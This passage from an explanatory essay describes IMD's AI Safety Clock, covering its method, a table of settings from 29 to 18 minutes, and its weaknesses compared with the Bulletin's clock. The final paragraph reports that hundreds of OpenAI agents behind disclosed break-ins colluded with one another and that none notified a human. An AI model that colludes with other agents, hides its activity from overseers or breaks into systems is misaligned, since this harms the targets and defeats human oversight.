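IMD's researchers assess how well AI systems reason, how independently they operate, and how far they can affect the physical world. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* explains that software tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and that the researchers combine this information with expert opinion. They also consider regulation and companies' own safety policies, which could slow the clock or turn it back. IMD (2025) gives the reasons for the first four settings.

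| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models; early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents; closer ties between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open models; American deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5; widespread business use of agents; AI in weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days; agents in everyday software; military use |

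IMD's clock shares several of the weaknesses of the Bulletin's. IMD does not explain how it converts a new model or a weakened law into a number of minutes, and outsiders cannot repeat the assessment because the software is proprietary. Some of the developments it described in March 2026, such as job cuts at the payments company Block and China's share of the market for humanoid robots, have little obvious connection with losing control of AI. Every move so far has been towards midnight, and at the average pace of the first 18 months the clock would reach it in the second half of 2028. IMD says that it is not making a prediction and, like the Bulletin, that it wants to raise awareness and not alarm.

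The AI Safety Clock has one clear advantage over the Bulletin's clock: it covers a single danger, loss of control, which the Bulletin's Board has never explained in its statements. Readers therefore don't have to work out whether a move was about AI or something else, such as North Korea. But the times on the two clocks are not comparable, because IMD's midnight is the point at which AI could do significant harm, which falls well short of the end of civilisation. The 18 minutes on IMD's clock therefore does not mean that AI is less dangerous than the Bulletin's 85 seconds would suggest.

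In March 2026 IMD also named developments that might move the hand next, including AI models starting to coordinate with other AI systems. Tang writes that hundreds of the OpenAI agents behind the break-ins disclosed in July had colluded, and that none had tried to notify a human. That looks very much like the coordination IMD meant, but its website still shows the March setting of 18 minutes.
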